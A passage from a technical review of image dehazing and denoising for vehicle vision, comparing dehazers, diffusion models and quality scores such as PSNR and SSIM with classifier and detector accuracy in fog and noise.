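Unlike t, K depends on the brightness of the scene as well as on the haze. With b = 1, it simplifies to (1 − J)/(1 − I). On the example sign at 50 m, K is about 2.9 for the dark parts and 1.4 for the light parts, although both have the same t. The network therefore has to account for each pixel's brightness as well as its distance.

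### Networks that go straight from hazy to clear

Most later networks leave out the scattering model and learn to turn hazy images directly into clear ones. They can in principle handle patchy haze and uneven light, which the scattering model handles badly. But training them requires pairs of hazy and clear images of the same scene, and real pairs are scarce.

The usual score for a dehazed image is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of the average squared difference from the true clear picture. Higher is better, and 20 decibels (dB) corresponds to a typical error of about 26 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Liu and colleagues tested networks on four small collections of real haze with matching clear pictures. On the collection with the densest haze, a recent direct network, VIVNet, scored 17.26 dB after training on that same collection, a typical error of about 35. It scored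 14.41 dB, an error of about 49, after training on a collection with lighter outdoor haze instead, which shows that distribution shift affects dehazers too.

Direct networks also tend to blur fine detail in heavy haze. If a faint digit could equally be a 3 or an 8, the output with the smallest average squared error is halfway between them, an 8 whose left-hand strokes are half faded.

Several research groups now give dehazers distance information from a separate network. *Can Large Pretrained Depth Estimation Models Help With Image Dehazing?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses depth estimators already trained on millions of varied images. The distances they estimated for a scene barely changed as its haze thickened. The researchers fed the estimators' internal features into five existing dehazers through a gate that can suppress unreliable depth information. On a dataset of real haze,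 PSNR rose by 0.34 to 0.65 dB, which cuts the typical pixel error by only 4 to 7%. The dehazers probably already infer much of this distance information.

### Diffusion models and their running time

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. For dehazing, developers also give the model the hazy picture, so that it generates a clear version of the same scene. Training on many photographs lets the model supply sharp texture where a network that predicts the clear picture directly would produce blur.

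Some designs reintroduce the physics of haze. *HNDiff* (2026) adds haze and noise together to its training images and varies the noise with the density of the haze, so the model generates more freely where the haze is thicker. *HazeFlow* (2025) rewrites the scattering model as a differential equation that leads from the hazy image to the clear one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* that models with explicit limits on transmission or airlight had up to 27% less colour bias on satellite images.

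HazeFlux starts from a general image-editing model and instructs it to remove haze. Without further training, the editor scored 11.94 dB on the four collections combined, a typical error of about 64 pixel values. After brief training on real haze, the complete system reached 20.98 dB, the best of the nine methods compared. On the densest haze it reached 18.01 dB, a typical error of 32, which is close to the example sign's contrast of 36 at 50 m in fog.

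Speed is the main obstacle to using diffusion models in a car. HazeFlux needs only four steps, but it takes 1.11 seconds to process a 640 by 512 pixel picture on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 15 m in that time. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hihaze*, reduced the process to one step. They timed seven methods on 3,328 by 4,096 pixel pictures with a workstation card. Theirs was the fastest at 12.9 seconds, HazeFlow took 15.2 seconds, and the slowest method took more than 17 minutes. Car cameras usually produce smaller pictures, but many per second.

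Direct networks need much less computation. The five that Zhang and colleagues improved need between 3 and 41 billion arithmetic operations for a 224-by-224-pixel image, or roughly 0.06 to 0.8 million per pixel. The figures for Hihaze work out at about 34 million per pixel. Operation counts only roughly predict running time, but a gap of 40 times or more is hard to close with better programming.

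### What inversion does to noise

Since the camera adds its noise n after the haze has weakened the contrast, inverting the scattering model with the correct t and A gives

J + n/t

The program recovers J and divides the noise by t. This table shows the result for the example sign in fog with a visibility of 100 m, when the noise has a standard deviation of 2 pixel values:

| Distance | t | Hazy contrast | Restored contrast | Restored noise | Contrast/noise, before and after |
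|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.74 | 119 | 160 | 2.7 | 59 |
| 25 m | 0.47 | 76 | 160 | 4.2 | 38 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 36 | 160 | 9 | 18 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 8 | 80 | 20 | 4 |

At 50 m, dehazing raises the contrast from 36 to 160 and the noise from 2 to 9, so the picture looks much clearer although the contrast-to-noise ratio stays at about 18. At 100 m, the lower limit of 0.1 on the transmission t halves both the restored contrast and the noise. He and colleagues point out that the recovered picture would be prone to noise without that limit.

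For a classifier trained on clear pictures, inversion replaces one distribution shift with another. It restores the sign's normal contrast, but the noise is four and a half times what the camera would have recorded in clear air. Rounding adds to the problem because, at 100 m, the hazy picture has only about eight brightness levels between the dark and light parts of the sign, and inversion spreads them into visible steps of 10.

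Noise also distorts the estimate of t, because the dark channel is the lowest of 675 values in each patch (225 pixels in three colours). In a flat patch with independent noise of standard deviation 2, the lowest value will be about 6 too low. That raises the estimate of t by about 0.03, so the program removes too little haze.

A trained network can produce a cleaner picture than the formula because it has learned to smooth away grain, which is rare in clear photographs. Since thin strokes can look like grain, it may also smooth away real strokes or sharpen grain as if it were a stroke.

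### Invented detail

When haze hides part of a scene, a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. Lin, Lin and Tan (2025) deliberately trained a model to do this in *Seeing Beyond Haze*. They fine-tuned a diffusion model to remove haze from night pictures, partly by teaching it to fill in whole regions of clear pictures that they had hidden behind artificial glare and noise. They acknowledge that the generated content may not match the real scene, and they let users choose how much the model generates. They recommend the method particularly for image editing, where a convincing picture may be enough.

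Common quality scores can rise when a model invents detail. Lin and colleagues tested their model on 440 real night pictures that had no clear versions for comparison, so they used programs that rate how good a picture looks. On one of these scales, MUSIQ, the model scored 60.29 with the additional generation switched off and 65.79 with it on. MUSIQ does not measure whether the added detail was actually in the scene.

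Even a dehazer meant to be faithful can change what is in the picture. *ProDehaze* (2025) warns that dehazers built on large diffusion models are prone to such errors, especially when the input is badly degraded. HazeFlux had a related problem after its first stage of training. An example picture looked far cleaner than the hazy input, but its fine structure was further from the true scene. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the compressed form in which the model processes pictures, which discards small details. They added connections that pass the hazy picture to the final stage, which raised PSNR on three of the four collections. Hihaze also takes fine detail from the hazy input where that detail agrees with the restored picture.

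One way to check a restored picture is to add the estimated haze back and compare the result with the original photograph. This would catch a model that had changed a clearly visible sign, but it could miss other invented details. *HalluGen* (2025), which deals with image restoration in general, describes invented details that fit the measured image because they involve only information the measurement did not capture.

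Fog creates such blind spots at a distance. At 150 m in the example fog, t is about 0.01, so the strokes that distinguish an 80 from a 30 change the photograph by less than 2 pixel values, which is within the noise. A restored picture of either sign would therefore pass the check, and the model may draw whichever sign was more common in its training pictures, with sharp edges and full contrast. Because the restored picture has no haze to lower a classifier's confidence, the classifier could report the wrong speed limit with near certainty.

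## Whether dehazing restores classification accuracy

A dehazed image can look sharp but show the wrong speed limit, so comparing a classifier's accuracy on hazy and dehazed images is a better test of dehazing for driving than judging how the images look. Dehazing usually improves accuracy if the classifier was trained only on clear images, and the gain can be large. It usually adds little if the classifier was also trained on hazy images.

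### PSNR and SSIM

Besides PSNR, developers often rate a dehazer by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which also compares its output with the true clear picture. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, give the standard definitions. PSNR depends only on the mean squared error (MSE) between corresponding pixels:

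PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE)

L is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255.

PSNR gives every pixel equal weight, but a classifier may depend on very few of them. Suppose the digits on a speed-limit sign fill 1% of a picture. One dehazer makes every pixel 20 values too bright, which gives an MSE of 400 and a PSNR of 22.1 dB. Another restores everything perfectly except the digits, which it paints the colour of the panel behind them, an error of 160 per pixel. Its MSE is 0.01 × 160² = 256, so it gets a higher PSNR, 24.0 dB, even though it has erased the speed limit.

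SSIM compares the two pictures one small window at a time. For a window x of the output and the same window y of the clear picture,

SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, and σ_xy is the covariance, which measures how closely the two windows vary together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by values near zero. The terms with μ compare brightness, and the terms with σ compare contrast and pattern. Identical windows score 1, and a picture's score is the average over its windows.

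When the example sign is 50 m away in fog with a visibility of 100 m, the fog raises the average brightness of a half-light, half-dark window from 120 to 198 and cuts its contrast to 22%. The brightness part of SSIM is then about 0.9 and the contrast part about 0.4, so the SSIM is a little below 0.4.

SSIM penalises excess contrast as heavily as missing contrast. If a dehazed image has the right pattern but k times the right contrast, SSIM's contrast term is about 2k/(1 + k²), which is 0.8 for both half and double the right contrast. A classifier may well be more accurate on the double-contrast image, because its early filters can set the weak edges in the half-contrast image to zero.

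### Eight dehazers in front of three classifiers

Pei and colleagues directly tested how haze removal affects classification. Their everyday photographs came from the Caltech-256 collection. At each of the five haze levels, they had 15,420 training images, a fifth of which they set aside for validation, and 15,187 test images. The classifiers were AlexNet, VGGNet-16 and ResNet-50, all pretrained on ImageNet.

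Six of the eight dehazers rely mainly on assumptions about haze or clear pictures. One uses the dark channel prior. Another estimates distance from the difference between a pixel's brightness and its colour saturation. A third assumes a clear picture contains only a few hundred distinct colours. The other two dehazers, DehazeNet and MSCNN, are neural networks. MSCNN predicts a rough transmission map for the whole picture and then refines it locally.

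These are AlexNet's accuracies in the heaviest haze:

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 71.7 |
| Clear | Hazy | 21.7 |
| Clear | Dehazed by MSCNN, the best of the eight | 42.5 |
| Equally hazy | Hazy | 51.9 |

Haze lowered the accuracy of the network trained on clear images by 50 points. Training on equally hazy images recovered 30.2 of those points (the mismatch loss) and left 19.8 unrecovered (the residual loss). The best dehazer recovered 20.8 points, about two thirds as many as training did. An engineer who chose a dehazer without running this test would probably have recovered fewer.

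Pei and colleagues also applied the same dehazer to the training and test pictures. Accuracy was about the same as when they trained and tested on hazy pictures without dehazing. This held at all five levels of synthetic haze and for their 4,610 real hazy photographs of 20 kinds of object, including signs, traffic lights, buses and trucks. Neither mixing several haze levels in the training set nor replacing the neural network with an older type of classifier changed the result.

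They think this is mainly because dehazing adds no new information to the image, and they suspect that dehazers also lose some information by distorting colours. To look for signs that AlexNet learns to dehaze internally, they reconstructed images from the outputs of its layers. In the examples, images from the early layers were still hazy, and those from the last layers were too distorted to judge.

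### Image quality as a predictor of accuracy

Pei and colleagues ranked the eight dehazers by AlexNet's accuracy, by PSNR and by SSIM to find out whether image quality predicts accuracy. The rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Correlation of accuracy with | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
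| PSNR | −0.31 | 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| SSIM | −0.24 | −0.52 | −0.07 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The correlations between PSNR and classification accuracy are weak and change sign. SSIM correlates more strongly with accuracy in heavy haze, but with only eight dehazers, a correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and none of these does.

The test was also hard for any quality score. Pei and colleagues measured accuracy with networks trained and tested on the output of the same dehazer. In that setting accuracy hardly differed between dehazers, so small random differences could have determined much of the ranking. The correlations are weaker evidence about a classifier trained on clear images, whose accuracy depends much more on the dehazer.

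Human judgement of dehazing quality did not predict classification accuracy either. The researchers chose ten dehazed pictures per class at β = 3 by eye, five that looked well dehazed and five that looked badly dehazed. VGGNet's accuracy was about the same on both groups.

### Where the dark channel prior helps most

In their companion study of image degradations, Pei and colleagues test one dehazer, the dark channel prior, with the VGGNet-16 classifier over a range of haze levels. The last column divides the accuracy points gained by dehazing by those gained by training on images with the same level of haze.

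| β | Clear-trained, hazy (%) | Clear-trained, dehazed (%) | Trained on equal haze (%) | Dehazing gain / training gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74.6 | 75.7 | 78.6 | 28% |
| 2.0 | 68.7 | 74.3 | 77.7 | 62% |
| 2.5 | 61.3 | 71.8 | 76.6 | 69% |
| 3.0 | 54.0 | 67.1 | 75.3 | 62% |
| 4.0 | 41.8 | 55.0 | 72.3 | 43% |
| 5.0 | 33.0 | 43.0 | 67.8 | 29% |

Dehazing came closest to matching training when the haze was moderate. In light haze there is little to recover, and the dehazer's own errors probably cancel part of the gain. In heavy haze, the usual lower limit of 0.1 on the transmission may be the problem. At β = 5, the transmission is below that limit for anything more than 46% of the way to the back of the scene, so the dehazer restores only part of the contrast there. At β = 3, this happens only beyond 77%.

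Training on hazy images gave higher accuracy than dehazing, even when the training haze was much thinner than the test haze. A VGGNet-16 trained only at β = 1.5 scored 55.1% at β = 5, 12 points more than the network trained on clear images scored on dehazed ones. Its accuracy on clear images fell by less than 2 points.

If anything, these conditions favoured dehazing. The synthetic haze came from the same scattering model that the dark channel prior inverts, and no camera noise was added after the haze had reduced the images' contrast.

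### Large gains and a sceptical conclusion

Hassan, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of haze and dehazing on deep learning-based vision models*, repeated the test with newer dehazers and found much larger gains. They also used Caltech-256. They trained VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on 92% of the pictures, all clear, and tested them on 5% in clear conditions and 3% in synthetic haze at three levels. The table gives the accuracy of VGG-16, which scored 62.4% on clear pictures. The first four dehazers listed are neural networks and the last four are conventional algorithms.

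| Dehazer | Low haze (%) | Medium haze (%) | High haze (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.60 | 36.40 | 21.54 |
| GCANet | 57.93 | 58.30 | 53.05 |
| PFFNet | 56.91 | 55.08 | 48.78 |
| AOD-Net | 57.11 | 53.46 | 39.63 |
| FFANet | 48.57 | 43.69 | 28.46 |
| Boundary constraint (BCCR) | 42.61 | 39.05 | 28.98 |
| Fast visibility restoration (FVR) | 33.80 | 36.32 | 26.98 |
| Colour attenuation prior (CAP) | 37.89 | 41.29 | 22.83 |
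| Dark channel prior (DCP) | 31.92 | 26.92 | 17.57 |

In high haze, GCANet recovered 31.5 of the 40.9 accuracy points lost, or 77%. The dark channel prior reduced accuracy further at every haze level. FFANet, whose developers had reported a wide lead over earlier dehazers in image quality, helped the least of the four networks. In low haze, all four conventional algorithms reduced accuracy.

Hassan and colleagues conclude that dehazing as a preprocessing step brings no substantial improvement and makes performance "unreliable and unpredictable". Their results support the claim of unreliability. In the same high haze, accuracy ranged from 17.57% to 53.05% depending on the dehazer, and no dehazer restored VGG-16 or VGG-19 to its accuracy on clear images. But GCANet's gain of 31.5 points does not fit the claim of no substantial improvement. Their conclusion also covers detection, where dehazing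 did less well, and their overview of the results mostly records only whether a score rose or fell, so it counts both GCANet's 31.5-point gain and the colour attenuation prior's 1.3-point gain as increases.

The ResNet-50 results also make dehazing look less reliable than it probably is. ResNet-50 is normally a stronger network than VGG-16, but here it scored only 26.78% on clear pictures, less than half of VGG-16's accuracy. It did slightly better in low haze, at 28.45%. Something probably went wrong in its training or in how the program prepared its pictures. The four neural dehazers lowered accuracy only for ResNet-50, in 8 of its 12 combinations of dehazer and haze level. They raised accuracy in all 12 for both VGG-16 and VGG-19.

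The clear and hazy test sets contain different photographs, so comparisons between clear and hazy accuracy need some caution for the other two classifiers too. The hazy set has only about 900 photographs, so a difference of a percentage point or two may be chance, but GCANet's gain is far too large to be.

The dark channel prior helped in one study and did harm in the other, which is harder to explain because both used Caltech-256 and a 16-layer VGG network. The studies generated haze with different software and may have used different versions of the algorithm. Their classifiers also differed. Hassan and colleagues trained only the final layers and reached 62.4% accuracy on clear images, while Pei and colleagues reached 81.0% with about half as many training images. A gain measured with one classifier may not carry over to another, even one of the same design.

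Hassan and colleagues did not train a classifier on haze, so their classification results cannot show whether dehazing works better than training on hazy pictures. They came closer to that comparison when they trained three detectors on real hazy pictures and then dehazed 100 test pictures. None of the four neural dehazers improved any detector's score. This test put dehazing at a disadvantage, because it made the test pictures less like the ones the detectors had trained on.

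Among detectors trained on clear pictures, AOD-Net and GCANet helped Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 but did little for EfficientDet. EfficientDet had the best score on clear pictures and lost the least to haze, so it had the least to regain.

### Fixed and retrained networks

Pei and colleagues found that the benefit of dehazing depended on whether the classifier was retrained. A fixed classifier did clearly better on dehazed pictures than on hazy ones, but training and testing on dehazed pictures was almost no better than training and testing on hazy ones.

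The same pattern appears in object detection on drone images. In their review of dehazing for aerial images, Zhou and colleagues tested six dehazers with the detector Faster R-CNN on HazyDet, a large dataset of hazy drone images. Each retrained detector paired with a dehazer in the table learned from that dehazer's output, while the retrained detector without a dehazer presumably learned from the hazy images themselves. Detection scores are mAP in percent at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

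| Dehazer | PSNR (dB) | Detector trained on clear pictures | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4 | 68.0 |
| SpA-GAN | 14.95 | 47.3 | 63.1 |
| LFD-Net | 15.70 | 51.9 | 63.5 |
| ASTA | 17.20 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| DCIL | 16.03 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| DehazeFormer | 23.27 | 61.6 | 68.6 |
| PSMB-Net | 15.37 | 65.0 | 68.9 |

With the detector trained on clear images, PSMB-Net added 9.6 points, while SpA-GAN took away 8.1. Retraining the detector without a dehazer added 12.6 points, more than any dehazer did without retraining, and combining retraining with PSMB-Net added only 0.9 more. SpA-GAN and LFD-Net still hurt performance after retraining, which suggests that they destroy details the detector needs.

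PSNR again predicted detection performance poorly. PSMB-Net helped the detector trained on clear images most, although its PSNR was almost 8 dB below DehazeFormer's. LFD-Net had a slightly higher PSNR than PSMB-Net but lowered the detection score.

Zhou and colleagues also tested segmentation, with different results. On drone pictures with synthetic fog, DehazeFormer raised the mIoU of the network trained on clear pictures from 14.87 to 30.39. Retraining without a dehazer gave about the same score, 30.95. Retraining on DehazeFormer's output gave 36.18, more than 5 points higher, but four of the other five dehazers lowered the retrained network's score.

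### Driving scenes with measured fog

*FogDrive* compares ways of handling fog of known density in vehicle detection, using simulated street scenes with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. The detector, YOLOv8-m, scored an mAP of 0.692 when trained and tested on clear pictures. The researchers then tested it on foggy pictures and on the output of three dehazers: the dark channel prior, an off-the-shelf DehazeFormer, and a DehazeFormer fine-tuned on matching pairs of clear and foggy pictures from the simulator. They also trained a separate detector at each fog density.

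| Visibility | Fog, no dehazing | Dark channel prior | DehazeFormer | DehazeFormer, further trained | Detector trained on fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.585 | 0.609 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.557 | 0.501 | 0.559 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.327 | below 0.438 | 0.647 |

The best dehazer at each density recovered 40 to 50% of the loss. Training on fog recovered all of it at the two lighter densities and 89% in the densest fog. At 100 m visibility, the fog-trained detector did slightly better than the clear-trained one did on clear pictures. The proposed reason is that fog fades background clutter but leaves every labelled vehicle visible, since none is more than 100 m away.

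The further-trained DehazeFormer produced by far the most faithful pictures, with a PSNR of 26.4 dB at 165 m visibility against 13.0 dB for the dark channel prior, but it helped the detector less. The dark channel prior's output had a lower SSIM than the untreated foggy picture (0.648 against 0.746). *FogDrive* attributes both results to the dark channel prior's exaggerated contrast, which gives the detector stronger edges but moves the picture away from the clear original and so lowers its SSIM.

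These results come from a simulator and cover only three sizes of vehicle. Each fog-trained detector was also tested at exactly the fog density it was trained on, while a real car would meet a mixture of densities. Both points may make the fog-trained scores higher than they would be on a road, but the gap in dense fog is more than 0.2, so it could shrink a lot without disappearing.

*PhysDNet* (2026) reports a somewhat higher recovery from dehazing alone. Its developers added fog with a visibility of about 50 m to real driving pictures and ran a detector that had not been trained on them. Their dehazer recovered 54.9% of the detection score lost to fog, and the best competing modern dehazer recovered 43.1%. The fog had lowered the score by only about 5.7 points, however, so the two dehazers differ by less than one point. The test did not include a detector trained on fog.

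*From Fog to Failure* (2025) gives more support to dehazing. It tested detectors on Foggy Cityscapes and reports that adding a dehazing module consistently improved detection, even though the combined systems had trained on that dataset. Scores in fog ranged from 0.485 to 0.615. One of the modules was AOD-Net, a small network that developers can train together with a detector, so that it learns to produce images the detector can use rather than images close to the clear original. Hassan and colleagues also recommend training the two together.

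### Drones in fog and what a detector misses

Pouladi and colleagues trained three sizes of detector to find small drones against the sky, replacing 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100% of the clear training pictures with foggy versions. They then tested each detector on clear pictures, on pictures with five densities of synthetic fog, and on the same foggy pictures after DehazeFormer had processed them.

Dehazing consistently raised the scores of detectors trained only on clear images, most of all in moderate and dense fog, but never to the level they reached on clear images. When the training set included foggy images, the scores with and without dehazing were very close, and sometimes slightly higher without it.

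In one video from their tracking tests, the benefit of dehazing depended heavily on how the detector was trained. Tracking accuracy starts at 1 and falls with every missed drone, false alarm or confusion between drones. In moderate fog, the smallest clear-trained detector scored 0.265 without dehazing and 0.988 with it. In the densest fog, it scored 0 without dehazing and 0.277 with it. A detector trained with fog in half its pictures scored 0.566 in that densest fog, and dehazing raised this to 0.663. For a detector trained entirely on fog, dehazing lowered the score from 0.578 to 0.494. The exact figures mean little because they come from a single video.

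Most of the errors were missed drones. As the fog thickened, recall fell sharply while precision changed much less. In *FogDrive*'s densest fog, the recall of the detector trained on clear images similarly fell from 0.623 to 0.253, while its precision fell from 0.808 to 0.689. Dehazing therefore improves detection largely by revealing objects that the detector had missed in fog. A sign classifier that receives cropped pictures could gain more or less than a detector.

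### Whether better dehazers have changed the verdict

In 2018, Pei and colleagues left open the possibility that better dehazers would help classifiers more. Newer dehazers probably have, at least when the classifier is fixed. The best of the eight dehazers Pei and colleagues tested recovered 42% of the accuracy AlexNet lost in the heaviest haze, while GCANet recovered 77% of the accuracy VGG-16 lost in the high haze used by Hassan and colleagues. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different haze and different classifiers. Within the second study, though, neural dehazers generally did much better than conventional ones.

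A newer dehazer is not always a better choice, however. In *FogDrive*, a method from 2009 matched or outperformed a modern network that had trained on the same kind of fog. *Compositional-Degradation UAV Image Restoration* (2026) tested detection on drone pictures with 43 settings of single and mixed degradations, which included much more than haze. The best restoration network raised the score from 0.097 to 0.252, compared with 0.542 on clean pictures, so it recovered about 35% of the loss. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) adapts its processing to the density of the fog and reports better detection than other dehazers, with an average mAP of 0.57, but this does not show that dehazing is better than training on fog.

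Dehazing networks also add a point of failure, because an attacker can make small changes to a hazy image that cause the dehazer to produce a misleading output.

Better dehazers have made less difference for networks that engineers can retrain. In the detection tests by Zhou and colleagues and by Pouladi and colleagues, dehazing added a point or less, or gave no consistent gain, once the detector had trained on suitable images. A good dehazer can still help a retrained network on some tasks, as the segmentation result with DehazeFormer and the gains in *From Fog to Failure* show. None of these newer tests measured classification alone. A direct update of the 2018 study would train one classifier on images of hazy signs and another on sign images processed by a modern dehazer, then compare their accuracy in real fog.

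## Whether denoising restores classification accuracy

A denoiser estimates a clean image from a noisy one. In laboratory tests, denoising has raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on clean images more consistently than dehazing has. Most of these tests used artificial noise of a type and strength the denoiser was built for, and the gains shrink or disappear with other noise.

### What averaging removes

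The simplest denoiser replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels around it. Averaging n pixels with independent errors divides the noise's standard deviation by √n, but it blurs anything narrower than the averaging window. For example, the two upright strokes of a 0 on a distant speed-limit sign might each be 2 pixels wide with a brightness of 40, separated by a 3-pixel gap with a brightness of 200, in an image whose noise has a standard deviation of 20.

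| Window | Noise | Strokes | Middle of the gap | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 20 | 40 | 200 | 160 |
| 3 by 3 pixels | 6.7 | 93 | 200 | 107 |
| 5 by 5 pixels | 4 | 136 | 136 | 0 |

The small window raises the contrast from 8 to 16 times the noise. The large window leaves the least noise but turns the 0 into a grey bar with no gap, because each window centred on the strokes or the gap covers exactly two dark columns.

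A median filter takes the middle value in the window instead of the average. It suits impulse noise because one extreme pixel barely affects the middle value. But a line one pixel wide fills only 3 of the 9 pixels in a 3-by-3 window, so the filter deletes it.

### From similar patches to neural networks

Better denoisers average only pixels that belong together. Non-local means looks for pixels with similar surroundings, even if they are some distance apart, and gives pixel j this weight when it restores pixel i:

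w(i, j) = exp(−D(i, j)/h²) / Z

D is the squared difference between the patches around the two pixels, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. Two points on the same stroke have similar surroundings, so they contribute heavily to each other's average, while a point in the gap contributes little. The constant h sets the strength of the smoothing. If h is too large, all the weights become similar and the method blurs like plain averaging.

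BM3D, a 2007 method that researchers still use as a benchmark, stacks similar image patches into a block and expresses the block as a sum of simple patterns. It shrinks the weak patterns, which are mostly noise, and converts the rest back into an image. Wu, Timofte and colleagues (2017) point out in *On the Relation between Color Image Denoising and Classification* that stronger noise makes similar patches harder to find.

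Neural networks learn from pairs of clean and noisy pictures. DnCNN, which Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser*, predicts the noise rather than the clean picture. For a noisy picture y, it computes an estimate R(y) of the noise and subtracts it:

restored picture = y − R(y)

The network is trained to predict the noise that the researchers added to a picture, by minimising the squared difference between that noise and R(y), the network's output for the noisy picture y. A noisy picture is already close to the clean one, so a network that predicted the clean picture would mostly have to learn to copy its input. The network has 17 layers, and each restored pixel depends on a 35 by 35 pixel region.

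Newer networks such as Restormer are transformers, which take longer to run. In *IDF*, Kim, Ko and colleagues (2025) measured 0.002 seconds for DnCNN and 0.03 seconds for Restormer on a 160-by-160-pixel image. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, Restormer would take about 0.4 seconds for a 640-by-512 image on the same hardware.

A diffusion model can also denoise a photograph if it starts from that photograph instead of random noise and runs only the last steps. As in dehazing, it can add sharp detail that was not in the scene.

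### Gains for AlexNet and VGG-16

To test how denoising affects classification, Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, denoised them and classified them with AlexNet and VGG-16. Without noise, AlexNet scored 59.2% and VGG-16 scored 69.6%. The table gives accuracy in percent without denoising, with the colour version of BM3D, and with one of their neural denoisers. The noise level σ is the standard deviation on the 0–255 scale.

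| σ | AlexNet, noisy | AlexNet, BM3D | AlexNet, neural | VGG-16, noisy | VGG-16, BM3D | VGG-16, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 57.8 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 65.8 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
| 25 | 50.8 | 57.7 | 58.1 | 61.3 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| 50 | 30.8 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 49.6 | 60.7 | 60.3 |
| 90 | 9.4 | 45.4 | 46.4 | 25.4 | 52.0 | 45.8 |
| 130 | 2.2 | 23.8 | 36.3 | 9.1 | 23.8 | 34.0 |

At σ = 50, the neural denoiser raised VGG-16's accuracy by 10.7 points and AlexNet's by 22.8. (The paper's text gives 22.4 for AlexNet, which does not match its table.) AlexNet gained more partly because it had lost more accuracy to the noise, but the denoiser also recovered a larger share of its loss, 80% compared with 54% for VGG-16.

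Higher image quality again did not always mean higher accuracy. At σ = 90, the neural denoiser had a slightly higher PSNR than BM3D (25.35 against 24.94 dB), but VGG-16 was 6 points less accurate on the neural denoiser's output. Another neural denoiser, TNRD, lowered AlexNet's accuracy at σ = 15 from 57.8% to 56.7%. The difference is only 11 photographs, so it could be chance. TNRD was also at a disadvantage because it processed each colour channel separately and could not use information the channels share.

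AlexNet classified between 2.5 and 3.5% of the photographs correctly when they were noisy but not when they were clean or denoised. For VGG-16 the share was 1.4 to 1.8%. Wu and colleagues argue that this can't be coincidence, because a random guess among 1,000 classes would almost never be right. But a network that misclassifies a picture usually gives close scores to a few similar classes, and a small disturbance can move the right one into first place. In one of their examples, AlexNet recognised a noisy soup bowl with only 19% confidence. Noise evidently caused more errors than it corrected, since it lowered overall accuracy at every noise level.

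*Deep Class Aware Denoising* (Remez, Litany and colleagues, 2017) suggests that noise may do less harm when the classes are broad. Inception-v3 kept its original answer for more than 85% of a few dozen pet pictures, even after the researchers added strong noise. They argue that the task is easier still if confusing two breeds of cat does not count as an error. In driving, telling a truck from a pedestrian is a similarly broad distinction, but telling a 30 sign from an 80 sign is a finer one.

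### Training and testing on denoised pictures

Wu and colleagues did not report training the classifiers on noise, which might have recovered some of the same accuracy without a denoiser. Paranhos da Costa, Contato and colleagues (2016) compared training on noise with denoising in *An empirical study on the effects of different types of noise*, though with older classifiers. They made 15 noisy versions of two photo collections, using five levels each of Gaussian, Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise, and restored every version with a median filter and with non-local means. They then trained a separate classifier on each version of the training pictures and tested it on every version of the test pictures.

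Classifiers trained on clean pictures got worse as the noise in the test pictures increased. For each noise, the best classifier was one trained on the same noise, but it still did worse than a classifier trained and tested on clean pictures. Denoising both the training and the test pictures in the same way gave slightly better results than leaving both noisy. Denoising never restored the accuracy reached with clean pictures, probably because the filters removed detail and texture along with the noise.

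Classifiers trained on denoised pictures did poorly on noisy ones because they had seen almost no noise in training. In a car, a classifier trained this way would depend on the denoiser working every time.

Several choices in the study probably limited the gains. The median filter used a window of 11 by 11 pixels, large enough to erase most fine detail, and non-local means used the same strength at every noise level. The study also used classifiers that drew straight boundaries between classes based on hand-designed summaries of each picture, rather than neural networks. One summary recorded whether each pixel's neighbours were brighter or darker than it, which even faint noise can change on a flat surface. A neural network can learn to average such errors away, so it might benefit less from a denoiser. However, *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) also reports lower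 error with denoising on small photographs.

### Noise the denoiser did not expect

A denoiser has to decide which variations are noise, and a network learns this from its training pictures. Kim and colleagues tested denoisers that had trained only on Gaussian noise with σ = 15. These are their PSNR scores in dB on stronger Gaussian noise, on salt-and-pepper noise in 2% of the pixels, and on real noise from smartphone cameras:

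| Denoiser | Gaussian, σ = 50 | Salt and pepper | Smartphone noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN | 15.87 | 24.02 | – |
| Restormer | 20.15 | 23.60 | 22.54 |
| MaskedDenoising | 20.95 | 29.74 | 28.65 |
| IDF | 25.73 | 33.38 | 32.08 |

A picture with Gaussian noise of σ = 50 has a PSNR of about 14.2 dB before any processing, so DnCNN hardly improved it. The typical error fell only from 50 to 41, which suggests that DnCNN treated most of the excess noise as part of the scene. Kim and colleagues' network, IDF, reduced the error to 13. For each pixel, IDF predicts weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the surrounding pixels, repeating the process up to ten times. Because it can only average, it has less opportunity to memorise one kind of noise.

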